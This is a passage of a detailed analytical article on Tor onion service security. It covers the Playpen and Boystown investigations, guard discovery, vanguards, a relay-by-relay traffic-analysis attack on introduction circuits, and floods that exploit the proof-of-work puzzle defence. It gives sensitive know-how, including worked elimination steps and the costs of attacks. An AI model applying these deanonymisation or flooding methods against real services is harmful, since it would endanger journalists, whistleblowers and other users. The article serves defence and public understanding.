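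That left prosecutors with too little evidence to prove their case. In March 2017, they asked the court to dismiss the case. They wrote that they had to choose between disclosing classified information and dropping the charges, and that "disclosure is not currently an option", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *US DoJ drops child porn case to avoid disclosing Tor exploit* (2017). They could have charged Michaud again later, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *The Feds Would Rather Drop a Child Porn Case Than Give Up*. Michaud maintained his innocence.

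Hennessey and Weaver think the judge was wrong to treat the exploit as essential. They argue that a faulty exploit would normally fail to collect evidence rather than produce false evidence. The defence could check the NIT's results against the site's logs, the recorded data and the computer that agents seized from the defendant's home. EFF objects that the NIT sent its results without encryption or any mathematical proof of who had sent them. Hennessey and Weaver reply that a forger would have needed to know about the secret operation in advance, control the suspect's internet connection and already have details of his computer.

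Their argument is convincing on whether the right computer visited the site, but weaker on whether the FBI searched for more than the warrant allowed. They acknowledge that only examining all the code could show that, and they propose that a neutral expert inspect the exploit if a court takes the possibility seriously.

Michaud's case lends some support to Tippe and Tippe's suspicion that agencies keep their methods out of court records, since prosecutors openly dropped the case to protect one. However, that method was a way to break into the browser, not a way to trace onion services through Tor.

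### The argument over running the site

The FBI defends this method mainly as necessary. Its agent wrote in 2013 that seizing the server would leave the users of the 23 sites unknown, because they could not be identified from the logs. Francisco and colleagues also wrote that the Playpen operation identified hundreds of people who "otherwise would have escaped detection". Some of them were abusing children at the time, and closing the site immediately would have left them free to continue.

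Defence lawyers called the tactic unethical, the Associated Press reported in *Child porn case dropped as US refuses to show software code*. For two weeks, a government server gave visitors access to images of real children being abused, and the FBI could not retrieve the copies they made. Michaud's lawyer, Colin Fieman, said this "violated common standards of decency".

US agents had done something similar in an investigation that began in 2005. They took control of the account that processed card payments for an abuse site, and customers kept buying access while the agents watched. Iacopino reports that the investigation led to 600 convictions. In the later Playpen operation, the FBI ran the site itself rather than its payment account.

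In a court brief, the ACLU focused on what the magistrate had not been told. It argued that the FBI already had the information for a narrower search of specific suspects, and that the FBI's method created security risks for people who were not targets. These objections would still allow a more limited operation, while Fieman's would rule out running the site at all.

The strongest argument for the FBI's decision to keep Playpen online for two weeks is that children were identified or rescued. But the published totals cover the whole investigation, including ordinary police work on the site's staff, so they do not show how many of these identifications and rescues depended on that decision. No one has published a count of the images that visitors downloaded during the two weeks.

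### Visitors, but not the server

The FBI could use these NITs only because it had already found the servers by other means. An investigator who has only an onion address cannot put code on the site's pages.

The copied server and the account records had already led the FBI to Playpen's creator, Steven Chase, so it did not need the NIT to find him either. A court sentenced Chase to 30 years in prison, according to DW's *Hundreds arrested in global pedophile crackdown*.

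A NIT can identify an operator who logs in to a seized site without realising that the police control it, and the Playpen warrant explicitly covered administrators. But if the operator has abandoned the service, the police may identify its users but not the person who set it up.

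## Tracing a server relay by relay

Even when an onion service leaks nothing, an investigator who has only its address can try to follow one of its circuits back to the server. He can find out which guard the service already uses, rather than wait for it to choose a hostile one. Tor's developers call this guard discovery.

### How an attacker finds the guard

Øverlier and Syverson did this in 2006. They kept connecting to their test server until their relay had come directly after each of its three guards. An attacker using this method also has to recognise his own circuit among the many that pass through his relay. He can send a signal along it to identify it, such as the empty cells Biryukov and colleagues used. According to the Tor Project's *Tor Vanguards Specification*, the current protocol still allows completely reliable signals that the service's operator cannot see.

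Knowing the guard's address narrows the search for the server from the whole internet to the machines that connect to one relay. An attacker can then break into the guard, force its operator to cooperate, or look for the server in internet providers' records of who connects to the guard. The Tor Project writes that attackers have bought traffic data for this purpose.

### The Boystown investigation

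Boystown was an onion service where people exchanged recordings of child sexual abuse. It opened in 2019 and reportedly had more than 400,000 accounts when it closed in April 2021, according to heise online's *"Boystown" forum*. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) searched for its administrator, "Phantom", for more than a year. Then a foreign agency told the BKA that he went online through a mobile connection from Telefónica, which had almost 43 million mobile customers in Germany.

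Phantom used Ricochet, a chat program that runs an onion service on each user's own computer so that contacts can reach them through Tor. The methods for locating a server can therefore also locate a Ricochet user.

*Investigations in the so-called darknet* (Moßbrucker and Bongen, 2024), published in September by two reporters for the German broadcaster ARD, describes documents showing that the BKA identified Tor relays four times in this one investigation. It twice identified the guards that connected Phantom's Ricochet to Tor, and twice identified relays used by platforms he ran, including a chat for leading members of several abuse forums. The reporters called these the first documented cases of "timing analysis" on the Tor network, although the 2014 attackers had also traced onion services through relays, using header signals instead of timing.

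heise online's *Boystown investigations*, which is partly conjecture, describes the likely method. An investigator who chatted with Phantom knew exactly when he sent each message. Because Tor forwards data almost immediately, a packet of similar size would pass through every relay on Phantom's circuit at nearly the same moment. If the BKA was watching several hundred relays, one of them would eventually be the relay next to Phantom's guard, and its connections would identify the guard.

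On 17 December 2020, a Frankfurt court ordered Telefónica to record, for up to three months, which customers connected to a server that the BKA had named. Moßbrucker and Bongen report that this server was one of the guards. Telefónica stopped after a few days because it had found the suspect, Andreas G. from North Rhine-Westphalia. In 2022 a court sentenced him to more than ten years in prison, followed by preventive detention. The judgment was not yet final when the reporters published their story.

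*Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024), by Tor Project staff, suggests why the search was so quick. A Ricochet user's descriptor is available only while the user is online, so the police could tell when Phantom connected and disconnected. It also helped that few people used his guard. The police would have been looking for a customer whose connections to that relay matched the times Phantom was online.

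This might also answer a question that Matthias Marx raised in *Law enforcement undermines Tor*. Telefónica reportedly deleted innocent customers' data immediately, and Marx asked how it could know who was innocent before it knew who the suspect was. The company could have deleted the data of anyone whose connections did not fit Phantom's hours, but neither Telefónica nor the police have confirmed this.

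A service's interruptions can also reveal its location, even if nobody has identified its guard relay. According to heise online, a drug and weapons forum called Deutschland im Deep Web went offline briefly every day because the operator's home internet provider routinely reset his connection. These interruptions reportedly contributed to the forum's seizure in 2017.

### What is disputed about Boystown

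Frankfurt prosecutors would neither confirm nor deny that they had used timing analysis, and the BKA declined to comment. The order to Telefónica is still strong evidence that the BKA had found a guard, because the order had to name the relay. How the BKA found it is much less certain.

Marx, a spokesman for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, reviewed some of the documents. He told Moßbrucker and Bongen that the documents "strongly suggest" the police had repeatedly and successfully used timing analysis on selected users for several years. Linow and Muno (2024) report in *Dark web* that he saw no evidence of a risk to people who use only Tor Browser, and that he said the known successes involved onion services and messengers built on them. The attacks took a great deal of effort and apparently worked in only a few cases.

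The Tor Project, which did not have the documents, published the reporters' questions in *Update on an upcoming German broadcasting story about Tor/Onion Services* (2024) and asked anyone with more information to share it. Two days later, isabela and pavel wrote that they believed the police had used guard discovery to identify one user of a long-retired version of Ricochet. That version lacked vanguards, the defence that fixes the second relay as well as the first. Ricochet-Refresh, the maintained successor to Ricochet, has included vanguards since June 2022.

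This reply is reasonable advice for today's users, but it overstates how decisive Phantom's old software was. In December 2020, even the latest version of Tor did not have vanguards built in. An optional add-on had existed since 2018, but *Vanguards lite* (Kadianakis and Perry, 2021) proposed the built-in version only on 20 May 2021, about a month after Boystown closed. Roger Dingledine later explained on the Tor Project's mailing list that the developers added it when guard discovery began to look more practical than they had thought.

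The reply also covered only Ricochet, but Marx, citing a later interview with Moßbrucker, wrote that two of the four successes involved ordinary version 3 onion services. In October, the Tor Project said it could not confirm whether the affected service had used vanguards, but thought it unlikely given the dates.

The published evidence does not settle the even more important question of whether the BKA ran the relays it watched. Heise online presumed that investigators had rented servers and added them to the network, which is the kind of attack that vanguards obstruct. But Moßbrucker had told the Tor Project about "broad and long-term monitoring of Tor nodes in data centres". If the police were recording traffic at other people's relays, vanguards might not have helped Phantom at all.

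It is also unclear how often German police have asked a provider to search its customers in this way, which prosecutors call "IP catching". According to *New surveillance method revealed* (2025), Deutsche Telekom said it had not done this in the previous five years, Vodafone would not comment, and the Frankfurt prosecutors could not give a number because no rule requires them to keep one. Dominik Brodowski, a professor of criminal law, told the ARD reporters that the order at least pushed the limits of what German law allows, since it could expose millions of innocent people. The court had considered it proportionate because the alleged crimes were so serious.

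### Operation Liberty Lane

Some relay operators think the Boystown investigation was part of a larger international effort called Operation Liberty Lane. The name became widely known among them in January 2024, when someone posted screenshots of US case files on Reddit. The poster claimed that the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency had developed a program called "Good Listener", which ran as many guards and middle relays as possible and used timing to identify visitors to illegal sites. It had supposedly unmasked thousands of people.

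The court papers that Marx quotes support only part of this. In one US case, prosecutors said they did not know how anyone had recovered the defendant's IP address, only that the United Kingdom had sent a "tip" that certain addresses had visited certain onion sites. The defence replied that US agencies had done more than receive a tip, citing 2018 emails in which the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations discussed "good listener" and "guard research". In June 2019, the head of the BKA thanked an American agent for a report that would be "useful for us".

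These emails are good evidence that the agencies were interested in guards and exchanged information. The rest is inference, including the claims that Good Listener was software for running relays and that the report to the BKA was about tracing Tor users. The defence lawyers also had a reason to make the American role look large. Marx asked the BKA for the email and the report, but it said it could not find them. According to Marx, the Tor Project considers the whole operation speculation, but he still began to doubt whether he should keep recommending onion services to journalists and whistleblowers.

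Relay operators suggested the link to Boystown on the mailing list before the German report appeared. Marx notes that the journalists also mention Liberty Lane, but the documents he quotes do not establish that the BKA found Phantom's guards through it. The American case concerns people who visited onion services, not the servers.

### Vanguards

Vanguards apply the idea behind guards to the next relay. In the default version, vanguards-lite, a service picks four relays in advance. For each circuit, it uses one of these as the second relay instead of choosing from the whole network. An attacker who connects thousands of times sees the service choose among the same four.

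The service replaces each of the four relays after a random period. It draws two random lengths of time and uses the longer, so most relays stay for a while but nobody can predict when one will be replaced. Kadianakis and Perry proposed a range of 1 to 12 days. The Tor Project's *Vanguards-Lite* now gives a maximum of 22 days and an average of about two weeks.

The formula for guards gives an attacker with 1 per cent of the relevant capacity an even chance of getting the second position after about 69 random choices. Without vanguards, he can make that many connections in an afternoon, but with them he has to wait for the service to replace its four relays in that position about 18 times.

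| Attacker's share of capacity | Connections needed for an even chance, without vanguards | Time needed for an even chance, with default vanguards |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 69 | 252 days |
| 5% | 14 | 56 days |
| 10% | 7 | 28 days |

The times are the Tor Project's estimates, and the connection counts follow from the formula.

Full vanguards also restrict the third relay. *Announcing Vanguards Support in Arti* (gabi, 2024) explains that the service chooses this relay from a set of eight and keeps each one for only 1 to 48 hours. Arti is the Tor Project's newer version of the Tor program. On circuits to a relay that an attacker may have chosen, such as a rendezvous point, the service adds a random relay after the third so that the attacker does not immediately see which relay is third.

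The different lifetimes are deliberate. An attacker can control a relay by running it himself or by breaking into someone else's. According to the Tor Project's *Full Vanguards*, the third relays change so quickly that a service will probably have stopped using one by the time an attacker has broken into it, so he has to run enough relays of his own for one to be chosen. The second relays are kept for longer, and waiting for one of his own to be chosen there would be very slow. He therefore has to break into a second relay or coerce its operator, and then do the same to the guard.

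The Tor Project designed the default version for services meant to run for no more than a month, and gabi recommends full vanguards for anything longer. But full vanguards make connections slower. The older add-on also had software problems, and Whonix's *Vanguards* reports that the privacy-focused operating system's developers disabled it by default. Somebody has to turn full vanguards on, so a service whose creator used the default and then disappeared will keep using it for as long as it runs. The default also replaces its four relays whenever Tor restarts, so each crash gives a hostile relay four new chances to be selected.

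Even full vanguards protect mainly against attackers who run their own relays and need the service to choose one. In a forum discussion of the Tor Project's reply, *Is Tor still safe to use?*, one user objected that someone who can watch other people's relays does not need the service to choose theirs. An attack published in 2026 shows what such an observer could do.

### Eliminating addresses one by one

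Nicolas Constantinides presented the attack in two papers. The first, *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services* (Constantinides and Vassiliou, 2026), appeared in February. In September, Constantinides and Rahimi published a fuller version with tests of the whole route from introduction point to server.

The attack exploits the long life of introduction circuits. Every request sent through the same introduction point takes the same route to the server for 18 to 24 hours, which gives an observer far more time than the ten minutes an ordinary circuit lasts.

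The attacker first looks up the service's introduction points in its descriptor and picks one. He then gets access to the headers of packets leaving that relay, either through the relay's internet provider or by breaking into the relay. The headers show where each packet is going and when. He cannot read the packets' contents, but the attack doesn't require them.

The attacker then sends the service an ordinary connection request and notes when the answer arrives. The introduction point must have forwarded the request to the next relay during that interval, so the relay's address must be among those the introduction point sent packets to in that time. Constantinides and Rahimi measured the interval for 16 public onion services and got averages between 0.5 and 1.8 seconds. A busy relay can contact hundreds of machines in that time, so the attacker repeats the request and keeps only the addresses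 that appear every time.

Suppose the introduction point sends packets to the following addresses, with letters standing for IP addresses:

| Round | Addresses contacted | Addresses still possible |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | B, C, E, F | B, C, E |
| 3 | A, C, E, G | C, E |
| 4 | C, D, H | C |

After four rounds, only C has appeared every time, so C is the next relay. A reappears in round 3, but the attacker has already ruled it out because it was missing from round 2. E takes longer to eliminate, perhaps because somebody is downloading a large file through it.

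The attacker now repeats the process at C. He ignores the introduction point's address, which will appear in every round because C acknowledges the packets it receives from there. He traces the circuit from C to the second-layer relay, then to the guard, and finally to the server. Full vanguards restrict which relay can be in C's position, but they do not lengthen this route, since the introduction circuit has four relays in either version.

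The method depends on other people's traffic changing between rounds. Constantinides and Vassiliou cite an estimate that about 1.4 million ordinary circuits are active in any ten-minute period, and they counted 8,634 relays that could serve as a circuit's middle relay. Most of the unrelated addresses a relay contacts should therefore soon disappear from the attacker's list.

### Nine successful runs

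Constantinides and Rahimi tested the attack on the live Tor network in January 2026. To avoid tracing anyone else, they ran the target service themselves and routed its introduction circuit through four of their own relays. Those relays had been public for 69 to 126 days and were carrying other people's traffic. The researchers used their knowledge of the correct route only to check the results. They kept the addresses in memory in disguised form and saved only the number of candidates left after each round.

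The attack found the server in all nine runs, and each of the 36 steps identified the correct machine. A run took between 101 and 770 rounds, with a median of 260. The relays contacted between 48 and 284 addresses in the first round of a step, and in a typical step no more than ten were still candidates by the third.

The last few candidates took much longer to eliminate. In one run, the introduction point's list stayed at three candidates for 152 rounds, until two disappeared at the same time. Constantinides and Rahimi suspect that another user had a long-lasting connection through the relay, but they had discarded the data that might have confirmed it.

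They estimate the duration of an attack with this formula:

`T = 31 s × N + 4v`

*N* is the total number of rounds. Each round takes about 31 seconds, one for the request and its answer and 30 for a pause that the researchers built into their program. An attacker could shorten the pause but would then see more of the same background traffic in consecutive rounds. *v* is the time he needs to gain access to one relay's traffic. He has to do this four times, for the introduction point and the three relays between it and the server.

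The median of 260 rounds takes 31 × 260 = 8,060 seconds, or 2.24 hours. If access to each relay takes an hour, the total rises to 6.24 hours. The last column of the table shows how long access to each relay could take if the attacker has to finish within 18 hours, the shortest lifetime of an introduction circuit.

| Run | Rounds | Hours at *v* = 0 | Hours at *v* = 1 hour | Hours at *v* = 4 hours | Largest workable *v*, in hours |
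|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fastest | 101 | 0.87 | 4.87 | 16.87 | 4.28 |
| Median | 260 | 2.24 | 6.24 | 18.24 | 3.94 |
| Slowest | 770 | 6.63 | 10.63 | 22.63 | 2.84 |

Nine successes in nine runs is a strong result for this setup, but the runs were not very varied. They took place over four days and used the same four relays, none among the largest on the network. Very busy relays contact more machines, and Constantinides and Rahimi acknowledge they do not know how quickly the attack would work on such relays. A real attacker would have to synchronise two clocks, but the researchers did not, because the program that sent the requests ran on the relay being watched.

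### Who could gain access in time?

The experiment did not measure *v*, the main uncertainty about the attack, because the researchers owned the relays and had access from the start. At four hours per relay, five of the nine runs would have exceeded the 18-hour limit.

Police who rely on treaty requests would be far too slow. After US prosecutors asked Iceland for help with Silk Road's server, it took nearly six weeks to get a copy. An intelligence agency that already records traffic at large data centres or internet exchanges might need only minutes. Constantinides and Rahimi therefore looked at where relays are and found that about 75 per cent of both the network's guard capacity and its middle capacity was in the "Fourteen Eyes" countries, whose intelligence agencies cooperate on intercepting communications. The group includes the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, which Moßbrucker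 and Bongen name as the countries with the most relays.

If each of the four relays independently had a 75 per cent chance of being in one of these countries, all four would be there about 32 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide to the risk, since a country's intelligence agency may be unable to read a local relay's packet headers within hours, or may be unwilling to share them to locate a drug market.

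The attacker does not have to succeed on the first circuit, because a service has three introduction circuits at once and replaces each within a day, usually with a different middle relay. Tor also lets an onion service use several relays from the same network or operator on one circuit. According to gabi, this keeps attackers from identifying a guard by noticing which relays the service avoids. The guard is the hardest part of the route to get around, because an attacker who cannot watch it may have to wait months for the service to change it.

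The 18-hour limit also matters less once he knows the guard. A replacement circuit normally uses the same guard, so he can spend days or weeks getting access to it and then send new requests. In the Boystown case, the BKA knew the suspect's provider and could ask that company who was connecting to the guard, so it did not need access to the guard itself.

### A shorter route for introduction requests

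Constantinides and Rahimi propose that a service keep its introduction points but rebuild the circuits to them about every ten minutes. Visitors would not notice, because the descriptor lists only the introduction points, not the relays behind them. An attacker would have to start over with each new circuit and would rarely have time to identify one relay and get access to the next.

The researchers assume, but have not shown, that ten minutes is too short for the tracing to work. Some of their steps took only three or four rounds, so an observer with immediate access to every relay could make considerable progress in that time. More frequent rebuilding also makes the service pick middle relays more often, giving hostile ones more chances to be chosen. This may not add much risk, since any visitor can already make the service pick new middle relays by connecting.

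The paper does not mention whether its authors reported the attack to the Tor Project, which does not seem to have responded publicly. If Tor's developers adopt the change, operators will have to install a new version to get it, so an ownerless service that nobody updates would keep its 18-to-24-hour circuits.

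## Capacity limits and floods of connection requests

An attacker who knows an onion service's address but cannot find its server may still be able to stop visitors from reaching it by sending enough connection requests to keep the server busy. The number of requests needed depends on the service's capacity and on how it selects requests when it cannot answer them all.

### Speed and everyday load

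Connecting to an onion service is slow even when nobody is attacking it, because the browser and the service first have to build several circuits. Lee, Kim and Kang (2025), in *Onions Got Puzzled*, measured an average of about 10 seconds with Tor Browser, compared with the 2 to 3 seconds typical of ordinary websites. The browser gives up after 90 seconds.

The six relays on the finished connection slow the data too. Older versions of Tor also limited each circuit to about 500 kb a second, according to the Tor Project's *324 rtt congestion control*. A sender could send only a fixed amount of data before waiting for an acknowledgement, and acknowledgements take longer to return on a longer route. Tor's developers have since introduced a limit that adjusts to conditions on the circuit.

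With the default settings of Tor's flood defence, one service can still answer an average of up to 250 connection requests a second, or 21.6 million a day. Biryukov and colleagues counted fewer than 20,000 requests a day for Silk Road's descriptor at one of its six directory relays. If all six received that many, the total would still be less than 1 per cent of the default limit. A slow processor or a badly written website may fail at a much lower rate, but an ownerless service with an ordinary audience is unlikely to reach the limit unless somebody attacks it.

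### Sharing visitors among several machines

Operators of busy onion services can divide visitors among several servers with Onionbalance, a program from the Tor Project. Each server runs its own onion service with its own introduction points. Onionbalance collects these introduction points and publishes them together under a single onion address, so a visitor reaches whichever server is behind the introduction point her browser picks. According to Onionbalance's manual, this spreads both the introduction requests and the rendezvous connections across the servers.

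rossulbricht (2019), in *HSv3 load balancing*, quotes a passage of Tor's specification that puts the maximum at 120 servers. A descriptor can list up to 20 introduction points, and Onionbalance can send a different list to each of six directory relays. The division is not always even. The Tor Project gives the example of five lists for six directories, where one list goes out twice and the machines on it get more visitors.

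Onionbalance divides connections among several machines, but it doesn't divide the work behind them. If ten machines all query one database, that database still has to answer every query. Somebody also has to keep the Onionbalance program running, because it publishes the descriptor that visitors need.

The main private key stays on the machine running Onionbalance, so police who seize one of the other machines do not get control of the address, and the operator can replace that machine without changing any keys. But each machine runs its own Tor program and picks its own guards. If ten machines keep one guard each, an attacker with 1 per cent of the guard capacity has a 9.6 per cent chance of being picked by at least one of them, compared with 1 per cent for a single machine. The descriptors can also show that a service uses Onionbalance, according to Onionbalance's security notes.

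According to the same notes, the program does little against floods aimed at introduction points. Lee and colleagues add that the program may leave visitors unable to reach any introduction point during an attack, and that nobody has tested whether an operator could add machines fast enough to keep up.

### Cheap requests and expensive answers

An introduction flood works because sending a connection request takes less work than answering one. To answer, the service must do a key exchange and build a new circuit, which also makes work for the relays on that circuit. The attacker doesn't need to use any of the connections he requests.

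An ordinary website can block or slow down the IP addresses that send too much traffic, but an onion service can't, because it doesn't receive its visitors' addresses. The Tor Project explains that most relays can't identify the source of a flood either, because the traffic appears to come from every direction. Only the guard on the attacker's own circuits can detect that one machine is building too many. Guards can limit how fast a single address builds circuits, but an attacker can divide the work among many machines.

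Introduction points can limit how many requests they forward in total. This protects the server, but the attacker's requests can use up the limit and keep visitors' requests from getting through. A CAPTCHA would not spare the server the work of building circuits, since the service can show one only after it has built the circuit.

The Tor Project's 2020 post *How to stop the onion denial (of service)* describes the problem as one of fairness. If all requests look alike, a service can only treat them equally, so whoever sends the most requests gets the most service. The post proposes that visitors distinguish themselves either by presenting anonymous tokens, which they might earn by solving a CAPTCHA or behaving well on an earlier visit, or by doing some computation for each request. Computation suits an ownerless service better, because tokens require somebody to issue them and decide who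 deserves them. Tor's developers built the computation version.

Software errors can further widen the gap between the work of sending a request and the work of answering it. A bug that Tor's developers fixed in September 2026 made a service try twice whenever a circuit to the rendezvous point failed. With repeated failures, the number of circuits for a single request grew exponentially, according to *tor daemon Changelog*, a digest of the official release notes.

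### Floods from 2015 to 2026

Floods have disrupted onion services for more than a decade. Lee and colleagues cite reports that drug markets and other onion services were attacked in April 2015, that attackers had exploited a bug for years before July 2019, and that an attack in January 2021 took most onion services offline.

From mid-2022, attacks disrupted the whole network. In *Tor is slow right now. Here is what is happening*, Isabela (2023) wrote in February 2023 that the attacks had lasted at least seven months and had at times prevented users from loading pages or reaching onion services. The methods and targets kept changing, and the Tor Project could not determine who was responsible. As in 2013, when a botnet overloaded the network, the disruption also affected people who had nothing to do with the target.

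The most detailed measurements come from 1AEO, a group that runs about 10 per cent of the network. Its *A Year Under Flood* (2026) lists ten episodes of flooding between September 2025 and July 2026. The group's relays rejected about 1.62 billion attempts to build circuits on 5 September 2025, the worst day for such attempts.

Another wave began on 25 June 2026. Open circuits on 1AEO's guards rose to 18.5 times their normal number, according to 1AEO's *Anatomy of a Circuit-Building DoS*. The group's first report, *Circuit-building DoS wave* (2026), put the increase in bandwidth at only 20 per cent, so most of the circuits were carrying almost nothing. Introduction requests were part of the load. 1AEO's relays were rejecting about 72 million of them a day on 25 July and about 5 million a day three days later.

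Most relays stayed reachable. 1AEO's *The Tor Network’s Circuit-Building DoS Wave in June–July 2026* (2026) found that the number of running relays fell to 4.8 per cent below normal in the worst hour. On 12 July, 12.3 per cent of relays reported a recent overload. These overload reports do not show the cause, and 1AEO stresses that they do not identify an attacker or a target.

Onion services' directory relays were affected more. On 27 July, their number was still about 37% below its June plateau, according to 1AEO's *The HSDir Population Was Still About 37% Below Its June Plateau* (2026). A relay that restarted lost its directory role for 96 hours, which may explain part of the drop. A Tor release of 28 October 2026 lets relays keep the role after a restart and limits how quickly a single circuit can send directory requests.

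An attack on relays that an onion service doesn't control can therefore make the service unreachable, and its operator can do little about it. SecureDrop's *Tor Proof-of-Work Defense on the Source Interface* recommends Tor's newer defence, which can protect a particular SecureDrop site, but notes that it cannot speed up a slow network.

### The client puzzle

That defence arrived with Tor 0.4.8 in August 2023. *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services* (pavel, 2023) calls it a ticket system in which visitors' computers solve a puzzle to get priority when a service is under load. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea against spam in 1992, and Ari Juels and John Brainard applied it to floods of connection requests in 1999. Lee and colleagues explain that few websites adopted it because it makes honest visitors wait. An extra second is easier to accept on an onion service,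 where connecting may already take ten seconds.

The service's descriptor includes a random number, called a seed, and a suggested puzzle difficulty, which Tor's documents call "effort". A puzzle of difficulty 100 takes on average 100 times as much computation as one of difficulty 1. The visitor's Tor program solves the puzzle automatically and sends the solution with its introduction request.

The service can check a solution with much less work than the visitor needs to find one. It rejects solutions that are wrong or that it has seen before. The seed changes regularly, so an attacker cannot stockpile solutions permanently. Each puzzle also includes the service's identity, so a solution for one site is useless at another. The puzzle's calculation changes with every seed, which makes special-purpose hardware a poor investment.

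Valid requests go into a priority queue. The service answers requests with the highest difficulty first, and older requests first when the difficulty is equal. A request without a solution counts as difficulty zero, so visitors with old software can still connect when the service is quiet. By default, the service answers at most 250 requests a second on average, with short bursts above that. Raising the limit during a flood would let more visitors connect, but it would also shift the load of the attack to the relays, which would have to carry the extra circuits.

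The time needed to solve a puzzle depends on the visitor's machine. The Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ* estimates that a puzzle of difficulty 10,000, the highest that visitors' software will attempt, takes about 40 seconds on a fast desktop, 55 on an older one and 115 on a phone from 2018. On processors that cannot run the fast version of the solver, the same puzzle could take 13 to 26 minutes, far longer than the browser waits.

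### How the difficulty rises and falls

The service recalculates the difficulty every five minutes. The Tor Project's *Common protocol* explains that more frequent changes would burden the directory relays, because visitors learn the difficulty from the descriptor. Researchers have used the published difficulty to help locate servers.

Under the original rule, the service raises the difficulty if requests that met the suggested difficulty are piling up or if it has had to discard requests that exceeded it. The new value is the total difficulty of all requests that joined the queue divided by the number of requests the service answered, or the old value plus one, whichever is higher. If the queue is almost empty, the service cuts the difficulty to two-thirds of its old value. Otherwise it leaves the difficulty unchanged.

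Suppose an attacker's computers can do 3,000,000 units of work in each five-minute period, where one unit solves a puzzle of difficulty 1. The service can answer 250 requests a second, or 75,000 per period. The attacker always solves puzzles of the suggested difficulty, which starts at 20, and stops after the third period. To keep the numbers simple, the table leaves out visitors' requests.

| Five-minute period | Suggested difficulty | Attacker's requests | Next difficulty |
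|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 20 | 150,000 | 3,000,000 ÷ 75,000 = 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 75,000 | 40 × 2/3 ≈ 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 111,000 | 3,000,000 ÷ 75,000 = 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 × 2/3 ≈ 27 |
| 5 | 27 | 0 | 27 × 2/3 = 18 |
| 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 × 2/3 = 12 |

At a difficulty of 40, the attacker can't send more requests than the service can answer. The queue empties, the service lowers the difficulty, and the attacker can again send too many. The difficulty therefore swings between 27 and 40 while the flood lasts. The Tor Project expects some swinging like this.

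A visitor can beat the attacker by solving one slightly harder puzzle. At a difficulty of 41, solving it takes about a sixth of a second on a fast desktop and half a second on the 2018 phone. The attacker needs about 40 fast desktops running continuously.

Visitors' software should also raise its own difficulty after a failed attempt, doubling it at first. Lee and colleagues rarely saw this in their tests. The service cannot notify a visitor's software that it has dropped a request, so the software has to wait for a timeout, 90 seconds by default, before trying again.

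### Which attackers the puzzles can stop

The Tor Project's *Motivation* describes three attackers: one person with a computer or two, a botnet of 500 machines that costs about $400 to set up, and a botnet of 100,000 that costs about $36,000. The designers hoped to stop the first two and wrote that a large botnet would require additional defences.

If every machine in the botnet is as fast as the older desktop in the FAQ, which can do about 180 units of work a second, the 500 machines together can do 90,000 a second. That is enough to fill the service's 250 places a second with puzzles of difficulty 360. A visitor can get ahead of them by solving a harder puzzle, which takes about a second and a half on a fast desktop or four seconds on the old phone. The 100,000 machines could fill every place with puzzles of difficulty 72,000, and visitors could not get ahead of them because their software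 stops at 10,000.

The Tor Project says that even an attacker who uses hijacked computers gives up the money he could earn by mining cryptocurrency with them, and that a laptop whose fan runs constantly makes its owner suspicious. Both drawbacks make a long attack less attractive, but someone determined to silence a particular service may accept them.

Puzzles also get harder when the flood of requests comes from real users instead of an attacker. If a news site publishes a sensational story, thousands of readers will raise the difficulty for one another. Some will give up, and the difficulty will fall again.

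### A day-long test

Lee and colleagues tested the puzzles on the live Tor network by flooding their own onion service for 24 hours from a single server processor. Without puzzles, most of their test connections as an ordinary visitor did not succeed within the browser's 90-second limit. With puzzles, the visitor waited only a few seconds longer than usual. The flood reached 505 requests a second in one five-minute period, but the rising puzzle difficulty kept the day's average to 47 requests a second.

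The test is good evidence that puzzles work against a small, unsophisticated attacker. It involved one service, and the researchers kept the flood small to avoid harming the network, so it doesn't show how puzzles would perform against a botnet.

Tor leaves the puzzles off by default, so an ownerless service has none if its creator never turned them on. SecureDrop has enabled them for new sites since version 2.9.0, but asks administrators of existing sites to turn them on themselves.

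Operators also have to choose between puzzles and Onionbalance. The machines behind Onionbalance can each create a seed and a difficulty, but the combined descriptor does not include them, so visitors' software receives no puzzle to solve. The machines still discard requests they cannot handle, but they cannot put visitors' requests ahead of an attacker's. As a workaround, the Tor Project suggests running copies of the same service on several machines that publish their descriptors at different times. Every copy needs the service's private key, which makes the key easier to seize.

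### Turning the puzzle against visitors

Lee and colleagues also found that an attacker doesn't need to overload the service to make it raise the difficulty for everyone. The original rule treats certain brief signs of congestion as evidence of a serious flood, and an attacker can produce those signs on purpose with relatively little computation. The service then publishes an extreme difficulty in its descriptor, and visitors' own software prevents them from connecting.

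In two tests on their own service, the researchers raised the suggested difficulty from zero to 27,636 and to 12,770. Visitors' software caps the difficulty at 10,000, so both values had the same effect. On a recent desktop, the average wait rose from about 10 seconds to more than 30, and about one attempt in ten timed out. On a mid-range Android phone and an older BlackBerry, the average wait exceeded the 90-second limit, and the attempts that succeeded took about 50 seconds. Connections became much slower on all three devices, but the researchers tried only one device of each kind, so the exact differences between them mean little.

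The service also answered fewer requests after the difficulty rose. It had been building more than 60 circuits a second for visitors, but it then built none for over two minutes and mostly fewer than 10 a second after that.

The first test cost $1.20 at Amazon's prices for rented computers, and the second cost $2.80. Keeping the difficulty high afterwards cost about 10 cents an hour. A plain flood of 250 solved puzzles a second, each with a difficulty just above 10,000, would require about 5,000 rented machines at a total of $478.90 an hour. Over a full day, the cheaper of the two tricks would cost about $3.60 and the plain flood nearly $11,500.

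The damage would continue after the attack ended, because the difficulty would take time to fall. If the service cut it by a third every five minutes, it would take 70 minutes to get from 27,636 to below 100.

### Inflation or congestion

Lee and colleagues trace the flaw to two limits that follow from Tor's anonymity. In other puzzle systems, a server can send each visitor a puzzle of suitable difficulty, or visitors can quickly find out that they have bid too little and try again. An onion service can't send individual puzzles because it has no circuit to a visitor until it accepts her request, and visitors can take up to 90 seconds to notice that a request has failed. The service can only announce one difficulty to everybody, through directories that are too slow for frequent changes.

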